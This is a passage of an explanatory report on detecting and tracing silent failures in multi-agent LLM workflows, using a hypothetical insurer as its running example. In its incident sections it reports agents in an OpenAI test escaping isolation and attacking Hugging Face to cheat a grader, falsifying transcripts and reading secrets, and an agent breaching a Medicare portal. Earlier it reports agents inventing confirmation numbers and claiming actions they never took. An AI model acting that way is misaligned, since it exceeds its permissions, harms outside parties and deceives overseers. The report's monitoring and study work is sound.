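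The SWE-Gym score also depends on a run's total length, which a live monitor cannot know. Failed runs there are shorter than successful ones, and a detector given the first quarter of a run can infer the total, since 15 calls in that quarter mean 60 overall. A monitor at the insurer that had seen 15 calls would not know whether 45 more were coming. A detector that used only the size of the trace reached 0.794 at the 25% point, and adding information about how the steps depended on each other improved it by almost nothing. On tau-bench, where length does little to predict failure, no detector at any point reached 0.70, the threshold that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance.

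### Early warnings in multi-agent runs

Other recent studies train detectors for unfinished runs. In *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor checks a multi-agent run after each step and either lets it continue or raises an alarm. The paper introduces AFTRAJ-2K, a dataset of about 2,300 runs by teams of agents on coding, mathematics and general tasks that require tools. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and LLM judges labelled these by vote. The researchers created others by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue.

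A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares many detectors on AFTRAJ-2K and on StepShield, a set of traces for safety monitoring. It reports each detector's AUROC and the share of successful runs it flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of failures.

| Detector | AFTRAJ-2K: AUROC | AFTRAJ-2K: false alarms | StepShield: AUROC | StepShield: false alarms |
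|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.505 | 99% | 0.883 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.709 | 100% | 0.956 | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code as judge | 0.736 | 100% | 0.905 | 54% |
| AgentForesight-7B | 0.838 | 90% | 0.834 | 78% |
| Dream2Discern (8 billion parameters) | 0.958 | 32% | 0.940 | 53% |

Most of the judges in Advani's study were fairly old, so these newer ones are a useful check. On AFTRAJ-2K, which contains ordinary failures, their performance again ranged from no better than guessing to mediocre. On StepShield they did far better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher AUROC than the specially trained detector. A judge's score on one kind of failure is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. One possible reason for the difference is that unsafe behaviour is often visible in an agent's actions, while a wrong calculation or a missing field can look normal.

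Dream2Discern starts from a small open model. It alternates between slightly changing the model's weights to worsen its predictions on known runs and training the model to predict correctly despite those changes. This is meant to get more difficult examples out of a limited set of runs. On AFTRAJ-2K, the procedure improved AUROC modestly over ordinary training, from 0.950 to 0.953 for one model and from 0.937 to 0.962 for the other. Most of the lead over the judges seems to come from training on labelled runs of the same kind, as with Advani's classifier.

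In one coding run, the agent CodeWriter wrote a correct function to find a median, but CodeTester, the agent responsible for checking it, replaced it with a function that finds a maximum. Dream2Discern raised an alarm at that step, two steps before the test reported a failure. The model trained without the extra procedure raised its alarm only after the test reported the failure, when an ordinary error log would also have caught it.

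The results on AFTRAJ-2K are probably better than an organisation should expect in practice. Zhang and colleagues excluded successful runs from the collection if they contained an invalid tool call or if an LLM judge found a step that strayed from its goal. Ordinary successful runs contain many such steps, and a detector trained without successful runs that include them may flag them.

A very early warning is also hard to interpret. Dream2Discern's training labels every part of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong, so a detector can score well by recognising difficult tasks. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by treating a run as healthy until the first uncorrected critical error. Warnings about difficult tasks and warnings about errors could both be useful to the insurer, but they need different responses. The insurer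 could send a difficult claim to a person before the agents start, while a fault at call 9 needs a correction at call 10.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector only on whether each run eventually succeeded, without detailed labels. With a target of false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures across four test suites. Older methods often caught many failures, but mostly just before the run ended. PrefixGuard can predict failure either within the next few steps or at any later time. Predicting further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, because many of the steps used in training came long before anything visibly went wrong.

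A monitor that checks a run repeatedly is also more likely to raise a false alarm during that run. If it had an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm after each call, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 11% of successful 60-call runs. The rate per run is therefore the one that matters, and Huang and colleagues use it to set their threshold.

### Correct results that broke the rules

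Most of the studies above count a run as successful if its result is correct. If a detector flagged a corrupt success, in which the agent broke rules on the way to a correct result, these studies would count it as a false alarm. *Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, measures how much a stricter definition of success changes the results. They ran three models on tau-bench and counted a correct run as a success only if the agent also followed the rules, described them accurately, reported data faithfully, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

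On the retail tasks, the success rate under the stricter standard fell from 79% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and from 68% to 16% for Mistral-Large-3, which dropped below Kimi as a result. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the tasks, but it also met the standard in all four on only 24%.

Some of these violations are serious. Mistral generated false prices and confirmation numbers, and GPT-5 sometimes agreed to do something but never made the tool call. Others may be minor, because the standard counts an unanswered question the same as a forbidden payment. The rates therefore measure how often passing runs contained a violation, not how much harm the violations could have done.

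An LLM judge found the violations, which seems to conflict with the poor results of judges elsewhere. The researchers manually checked 150 of its findings and confirmed 89%. They also confirmed 94% to 95% of 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks. These checks measure the judge's precision but not how many violations it missed, which was the main problem with Advani's judges. The judge also had the policy, the correct solution and the complete transcript, and it answered specific questions about each. Such questions may be easier than deciding whether a whole run succeeded, although Advani's judges gained little from a checklist.

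Some explicit rules can be checked without a judge. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for using tools in tau2-bench's retail tasks and checked them with a compact model of the agents' behaviour. They found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs, or 8%. Cao and colleagues report far higher rates, but their six broad standards cover much more than these five precise rules.

At the insurer, a program could detect a payment made without the required second approval by checking whether an approval call came before call 58. But neither this check nor a comparison of the amounts would catch a letter that gave the customer a false reason for the decision.

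### What happens when failures are rare

Most of the tests above contain a much higher share of failures than a working system would. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims and 2%, or 200, fail silently. A detector with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% finds 120 of these failures, misses 80, and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 successful claims. The insurer gets 1,100 alerts, of which only 120, about 11%, are real.

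In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). With a recall of 60%, it changes as follows:

| Silent failures | False-alarm rate | Real alerts in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| 2% | 10% | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| 2% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 55% |

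These are realistic values. Naagarajan and Streif report that their activation-based detector has a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it. Dream2Discern has strong results on AFTRAJ-2K, but if 2% of runs failed, a threshold that caught 95% of the failures would produce 190 real alerts and about 3,130 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

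Reducing false alarms improves precision more than finding more failures does. Perfect recall would raise the precision of the detector in the example only from 11% to 17%, while cutting its false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 55%. The insurer should therefore ask for a detector's recall at a low false-alarm rate, which AUROC does not measure.

A detector with 11% precision can still be worth using. If the insurer reviewed 1,100 claims at random, it would expect to find 22 failures, and reviewing the 1,100 flagged claims finds more than five times as many. Whether this justifies the reviews depends on how long each one takes and how much a wrong payment costs. At ten minutes per alert, the reviews would take about 183 hours, or roughly an hour and a half for each failure found. The insurer would also need to review some of the other 8,900 claims to find any of the 80 failures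 that the detector missed.

Checks against the system's own records avoid much of this problem. A program that compares the exclusions in the case file with those in the policy database raises an alert only when the two differ, so it would produce few false alarms however rare the fault is. This check would have stopped the flood claim at call 9. But someone has to think of the comparison beforehand, and statistical detectors are most useful for failures that nobody anticipated.

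## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

The insurer may learn from a detector that a claim probably went wrong, but an engineer still has to find out what to repair. Researchers help by sorting failed runs by type of mistake and trying to identify the agent and step that caused each failure.

### Sorting failures into kinds

The best-known classification is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and revised their definitions until expert annotators applied them consistently. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. MAST groups 14 failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification.

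The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. An LLM judge labelled most of them, so the kappa of 0.88, which measures agreement among the experts, does not apply to most of the labels. The runs also used older models, such as those of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. Newer models may make the same kinds of mistake in different proportions, so the categories are likely to stay useful for longer than the counts.

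The flood claim fits at least two of MAST's modes. The intake agent withheld information from another agent, and the coverage agent did not fully verify what it received. A tally of failure modes would therefore count this wrong payment twice.

Later schemes divide communication and tool use more finely. Zhou and colleagues separate missing fields from altered, outdated and lost messages. Who&When Pro, a 2026 collection of failed runs, has a category for wrong tool parameters or invocations. The omission at call 9 also fits this category, because the intake agent left the exclusions out of a call's parameters. Engineers will probably look at the handoff if they file the omission as a communication failure, and at the format of the case file if they file it as a tool failure.

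TRAIL, a 2025 collection of 143 traces, marks every error in a trace instead of giving each run a single label. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one error in 81% of its traces, with an average of four.

### Naming an agent and a step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, after which the run could no longer succeed. Engineers need this because they can't work out which of 60 calls to inspect from a failure's category alone. In practice, researchers often define the decisive step slightly differently, as the earliest step where substituting a correct one and letting the run continue from there would turn the failure into a success.

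*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs in two parts. The 126 "algorithm-generated" runs come from a system that assembles a new team for each task, and have at most ten steps. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a fixed team under a coordinator, and average 52 steps. The first methods had a language model read the whole trace at once, go through it step by step, or locate the error by binary search. At best, they identified the correct step in 25.5% of the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% of the hand-crafted ones.

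Accuracy has since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that identifies the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The method first maps which steps use information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what later steps did with them, and asks a language model to choose the decisive step.

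In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16. The number of shared films reported at step 19 was five, but the correct number was six. The table contained the missing film, so DeFA attributed the error to the comparison at step 16, as the human annotators had. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between errors but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy over the whole benchmark fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Information about how one error led to another seems to help a model identify where the failure began.

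Two other recent methods give a trace to an open model and read that model's activations. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained its method on other failed runs with labelled steps and reached 45.4% on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When and 33.3% on the hand-crafted part. SOAP, from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reached 47.6% and 34.5%, but was tested on only half of the runs. It builds its reference from failed runs without step labels and uses a small labelled set to choose its settings. The model that reads the trace can be different from the one that ran the agents, so an insurer that rents its model could still use either method.

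DeFA's 52.7% is the highest of these results, but small differences between papers mean little. Published accuracies for CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a graph of causes from a trace, range from 2.3% to 29.3% on the hand-crafted part, depending on the model and set-up. Accuracy is also much lower on long runs. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of the Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, the group that would include the insurer's 60-call workflow.

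### Errors planted in successful runs

Who&When Pro is much larger, with about 12,000 failed runs. It plants errors in successful runs, so the location of each error is known without annotation.

Accuracies on Who&When Pro are far higher than on Who&When. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, and ReCast in 91.4% of 1,251 after training on other runs from the same collection. Training does not explain the whole difference. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna go through the traces step by step without training for the task, and it scored 63.6% on Who&When Pro but only 32.0% and 19.0% on the two parts of Who&When.

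One reason is that the runs have fewer steps to choose from. In the same tests, a random guess was right 25.7% of the time on Who&When Pro, 16.4% on the algorithm-generated runs and 5.8% on the hand-crafted ones. A planted error may also stand out because a competent agent wrote the steps before it. An accuracy of 91.4% is therefore good evidence that a method can find this kind of planted error, but weak evidence that it can find errors agents make on their own.

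Finding a planted error was also easier than classifying it. At best, DeFA classified the error correctly in 41.0% of the 300 runs, about half as often as it found the faulty step. An organisation that uses a model to count its failures by type should first compare a sample of the labels with human judgments.

Even on the same collection, results vary widely between studies. Deng and colleagues asked three models to read each whole trace at once, and the models found the right step in 68% to 72% of cases. Jin and colleagues used the same basic approach with three other models and a larger sample, and their models found the right step in only 21% to 33% of cases.

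### Why the agent is easier to find than the step

In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Part of the gap arises because each run has more steps than agents, with averages of 51.6 steps and 5.7 agents, or about nine steps per agent. A model that named the right agent 59.8% of the time and then guessed at random among that agent's steps would find the right step in about 6.6% of runs. GPT-4o's step accuracy was hardly better than that, so it may have been able to identify which agent failed but not at which step.

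Newer models show the same gap. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed each of the 184 traces in a single pass, it identified the right agent in 62.5% of them and the right step in 14.7%.

Later steps can also look more like the cause of a failure than the original error does, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call "downstream contamination". In one run, a browsing agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its failed attempts to recover in the following steps were easier to notice than the click. Similarly, a plausible but wrong argument in a tool call may lead to a series of error messages, and a model that evaluates each step separately may identify the last retry as the cause.

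SOAP is designed to correct this. It gives each step a suspicion score S, then changes that score to S + γB, where B is the average suspicion score of the later steps, weighted by how much each depends on this one, and γ sets the strength of the correction. It estimates dependence from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on earlier text when it reads a later step. The correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the algorithm-generated runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the longer, hand-crafted ones.

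An engineer may not need the exact step, because they will read the surrounding ones anyway. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA beat reading the whole trace at once by almost 35 percentage points at finding the exact step, but by only about 3 points when an answer within three steps counted as correct. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole trace at once did slightly better than DeFA on this looser measure. But three steps either way covers most of a ten-step run, so the looser results are weak evidence about the insurer's 60 calls.

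### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. If the insurer's logs had the same gap, an engineer could see that the coverage agent had found no exclusion, but not whether it had overlooked the flood exclusion or never received it. The coverage agent would be responsible if it had overlooked the exclusion, but if it had never received it, the likely source of the failure would be the intake agent.

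*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this missing information matters. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single-agent program for software repair. Each trace includes the agents' inputs, their instructions, the system's design and the tool records. Chen and colleagues removed some of these and asked GPT-4o to find the cause of each failure.

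| Record available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' instructions and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points (a 76% relative gain) and agent accuracy by 12 points (22%). Inputs helped more than the other information. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from outputs alone, so the traces may not contain enough information to support some of its labels.

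For the insurer, this is a strong argument for recording the content of messages and tool calls, which common trace formats leave optional. But a full record is far from enough, since GPT-4o still missed the right step in 70% of cases. GPT-4o is several generations old, and stronger models may do better.

Replaying part of the workflow raised step accuracy further, from 30.3% to 33.3%, but barely changed agent accuracy. The model first proposed up to three causes. A program then replayed the run, changed the request at the suspected step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. Because the replay did not continue to the end of the task, it could show that a correction improved the agent's immediate behaviour but not that it would have made the run succeed. The insurer would have to use a simulated payment service for such replays to avoid sending real money.

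In the Magentic-One runs, the model was worst at locating early errors, which is discouraging for latent faults. It found the right step in 52% of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 8% when it was in the first third. Most decisive errors in that system happened early. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until later work fails, just as the intake agent's case file looked complete. The other two systems did not show this pattern, so it may depend on how a coordinator plans and replans the work.

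### The rule that always names the last step

Naagarajan and Streif make the more basic criticism that a method can score well without reading the trace. They tested attribution on five groups of failures from their SILENT-Bench collection. In three groups, a rule that always named the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, and no method they tested did better. In the other two, the rule was right in 15% and 41% of cases.

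The rule did so well because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs. In most of these failures, the agent gave up without taking a harmful action, so no step made success impossible. For these runs, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

They used replay to find out how many failures had a decisive step in the stricter sense. At each point in a failed run, a program checked whether the correct remaining actions could still bring the database to the correct final state. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. They then tested simple position rules on a few verified failures. The last-step rule lost its earlier advantage, and the best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing.

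The criticism is a convincing warning about labels, but the most striking percentages partly reflect a convention that Naagarajan and Streif chose, as they acknowledge. When they told an open model that the label for an abandoned task marked the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group. Before that, the model had mostly been looking for an earlier cause, which is probably what an engineer would want.

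Replay confirmed a decisive step in 66 of the 596 failures, but the others may still have had a cause. For example, an agent might misunderstand a request at its second step and give up at its fifth without changing the database. Replay would find no decisive step because the run could have succeeded until the end, yet correcting the misunderstanding might have let it succeed. The share of failures with a decisive step also varies with the task and the definition of success. Replay confirmed one in 87% of a set of telecom failures. In a set of software-repair failures, the share was 8% when success required the repaired program to pass its tests, but 52% when it required only that the correct repair could still be applied.

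### Which methods still do better than a fixed rule

Position matters less on Who&When because its annotators did not place their labels by such a convention. The best simple rule for the algorithm-generated runs was to name the first step, which was right 15.9% of the time. For the hand-crafted runs, it was to name the last step, which was right 12.1% of the time and beat the original best result on those runs.

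Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results with these rules. Besides CHIEF, the results covered RAFFLES, in which one model proposes a cause and others evaluate it; AgenTracer, a small model trained for attribution; and CORRECT, which looks up known error patterns. A result kept its advantage if the 95% interval for its gain over the rule was entirely above zero.

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
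|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, keeps its advantage | 27.6%, keeps its advantage |
| AgenTracer | 37.3%, keeps its advantage | 20.7%, not clearly better |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, keeps its advantage | 17.2%, not clearly better |
| CHIEF | Not included | 29.3%, keeps its advantage |
| Best original Who&When result | 25.4%, not clearly better | 8.6%, worse than the rule |

AgenTracer also kept its advantage on the algorithm-generated runs, with 42.9% accuracy, when it received the correct answer to the task. Six of the ten results passed. These results rely on accuracies that the methods' developers reported, because Naagarajan and Streif could not run the specialised models. None of the methods they did run on agent traces was clearly better than a fixed rule after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

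A rule that always names the second step was right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, more than the best original result. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still scored well above it. DeFA, ReCast and SOAP were not in the comparison, but choosing the best fixed step for each part of Who&When would be right in only about 22% of all 184 runs, less than half of DeFA's 52.7%. The best recent methods therefore seem to use information from the traces, but any new benchmark should include the score of a fixed rule.

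### One culprit or several?

Attribution usually assumes that one agent and one step are to blame. In the flood claim, the answer depends on the definition.

| Definition of the decisive step | Result for the flood claim |
|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed, as in Who&When | Call 9, in which the intake agent leaves out the exclusions |
| The point where an agent responsible for checking misses its chance to correct the error, as in TraceElephant | The coverage agent's decision, if checking the original policy was its job |
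| The first change to the system after which correct actions can no longer produce the correct result, as in SILENT-Bench | Call 58, in which the payment agent sends the money, if the case file could still be corrected until then |

Blaming the intake agent identifies where the false information entered the workflow. Chen and colleagues would blame a checker, because an upstream mistake remains recoverable as long as another agent has the task of catching it. But the insurer had not told the coverage agent to compare the case file with the original policy, so under their definition the intake agent would probably be responsible after all. Blaming the payment is most useful for deciding where to put a final check, though it helps least in finding the cause.

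The table omits the case file's format because the format existed before the run and has no step number. A required exclusions field in the case file would have prevented the payment. A correction by either the intake agent or the coverage agent would have too, so all three pass the test of whether a correction would have changed the outcome. Choosing the earliest step selects the intake agent over the coverage agent, but it gives no reason to think that the intake agent is the best thing to fix.

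In other failures, no single correction is enough. Suppose the assessment agent leaves one repair invoice out of a valid claim at call 30 and another at call 40. Correcting only one of these mistakes would still leave the payment too low, so neither step meets the Who&When definition, although both are wrong.

People also disagree about where failures begin. Three experts labelled TraceElephant using the full traces, but their first-round labels still differed. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts resolved their disagreements by discussion. If a method outputs a step that differs from the final label, one of the experts may therefore have considered that step reasonable too.

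A ranked list of possible causes is more useful in such cases than a single answer. On the TraceElephant runs from the system that assembles its own teams, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 35.7% of cases and in its top five in 78.0%. An engineer can easily read five steps, and the list could include both the omission at call 9 and the coverage decision. It would still not include the optional field, which the engineer would find only by asking why the system accepted call 9.

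## Incidents and field studies of deployed agents

An engineer can trace a failure only after someone has noticed it. Incident reports show what alerted people to real failures and how long they took to notice. The most detailed public record concerns agents that attacked another company during a test. Few business workflows will do this, but the record includes the dates on which staff received warnings and how they responded, details that companies rarely publish.

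### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored the test, so they could cheat it.

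OpenAI published a technical report in August that includes the dates of its own alerts. The table combines them with Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | A scan of OpenAI's research network | A security tool, then OpenAI's responders | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
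| July 4–5 | An outage of the service that hosted the message board | OpenAI's monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on July 7 |
| Shortly before July 16 | Suspicious activity in production systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | Unusual calls involving identities and access rights | The security tool, then OpenAI's responders | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
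| July 20 | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the attack. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, and OpenAI does not explain why. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision, because the tool had already detected the activity.

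When the outage occurred eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance. Responders had found it on June 27, so the company must have lost the information between the two groups, much as the insurer's agents lost the flood exclusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

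### Damage as the alarm

Heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage of a shared service on July 4. While restoring the service, responders discovered an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. Agents had obtained administrator access on June 26, so this access went undetected for about nine days. If the agents had sent fewer requests, the service might have kept running and the access might have stayed hidden for longer.

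When operators discover a failure only through the damage it causes, the detection delay depends on how visible the damage is. The insurer would soon notice if its agents emptied a bank account by repeating payments, but a single wrong payment of €8,400 would not stop any service, and the customer who received it would have little reason to complain. An insurer that relied on complaints would rarely hear about invalid claims it had paid, though it would hear about valid claims it had refused.

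When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it blocked the routes the agents had used. Within two days, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Many of the test's tasks seem to have been impossible, a cause that the rebuild left in place. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. They also became more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so some of this difference may come from the extra time they spent on hard tasks.

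The impossible tasks, which the test's designers created unintentionally, are latent conditions in Reason's sense. Business workflows contain such tasks too, for instance when a policy file is missing or an agent lacks permission to open it. Without the file, the insurer's coverage agent might take the exclusions from an outdated copy, though it probably wouldn't attack anyone to get the current one. A monitor could watch for agents that keep working without access to something the task requires, and send the affected claims to a person.

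### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", which is about one to five days after agents first obtained internal data from the company's servers. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model sorted Hugging Face's security records, and combining the signals it picked out revealed the intrusion.

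This success is consistent with the earlier tests, in which LLM judges did better on unsafe behaviour than on ordinary errors. An intrusion involves many actions that are unusual for the system under attack.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were involved. The alert on July 19 came from later activity inside OpenAI's systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken even longer to connect its agents to the attack.

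The alert also came more than eight days after agents first obtained Hugging Face's data, and responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. When agents act this quickly, the time from alert to halt is worth measuring separately from the detection delay.

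OpenAI claims that its current monitors, which read the reasoning that models write before they act, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. In a test with 30,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per agent would produce 30 false alerts. Staff who had seen 30 false alerts might well dismiss the next alert, as the on-call staff in effect did on June 27.

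### How independent the evidence is

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues provides an outside check on what the agents did, but hardly any on how OpenAI responded. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and the messages from the main board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted their analysis to July 7–13. Wijk and colleagues give the formal scope as June 26 to July 13, but almost all their transcripts date from July 7 or later.

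The outside investigators' scope did not include OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned changes, so the account of who at OpenAI saw which warning comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000.

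The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant communication. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore best read as estimates.

Some transcripts may also be wrong. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and the investigators found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents could not alter. This is another reason for the insurer to check the trace against the bank's records, which the insurer's agents cannot alter.

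### Twelve weeks before anyone told the government

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent gained access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read any patient's records.

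Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The access happened on June 18 UTC, or early on June 19 in eastern Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access to the portal | June 19 | – |
| OpenAI has documented the access | By August 12 | 54 days at most |
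| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | 83 days |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | September 11 | 84 days |
| The team confirms the weakness and the agency takes the portal offline | September 15 | 88 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | September 19 | 92 days |

OpenAI discovered the access in August while searching old evaluation and training runs for unintended behaviour. No alert had sounded when the access occurred, and the records had existed for weeks before anyone searched them for such behaviour. An organisation that deletes its traces after 30 days could not have found it this way.

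OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before it told the agency. It said it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Its email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then took four more days to confirm the message, which it had to do before it could act. Slow detection probably accounted for more than half of the 88 days before the portal went offline, and slow communication for most of the rest.

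Services Australia did not detect the access itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister promising in September that investigators would examine why. On November 10 the government published 18 recommendations, including one to consider compulsory incident reports, but withheld the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore has no official explanation of what the agency's monitoring recorded or missed. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive agrees that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

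### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

By the time of that inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. Its retrospective review covered billions of runs. An incident rate calculated from these two numbers would mean very little, because many of the runs may have had no access to outside systems, a single run can affect several organisations, and the review was still finding cases. A useful rate would need the number of runs that could have caused such an incident, which OpenAI has not published.

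The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for them. OpenAI, for example, was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Suppose two insurers each make 100 wrong payments that nobody notices at the time. One reviews all its old claims and finds 90, while the other waits for complaints and hears about five. An incident database would show 18 times as many errors for the first insurer, although both made the same number.

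Rates from test environments are just as hard to transfer. OpenAI removed some safeguards for ExploitGym to measure its models' maximum capabilities. In a later experiment, it found that agents using the same instructions and software as its customers could be less than a hundredth as likely to compromise outside infrastructure. That result is preliminary, and it concerns behaviour that the instructions are meant to discourage. It is not evidence that the same instructions would stop an agent from leaving a field out of a case file.

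### How organisations run agents in practice

Incidents are exceptional failures, so learning how organisations normally use agents requires a different kind of study. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

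| Finding | Share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check outputs | 74% | 31 |
| An LLM judge checks outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 |
| The team defines the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 |
| The team evaluates the agent without a benchmark | 75% | 20 |

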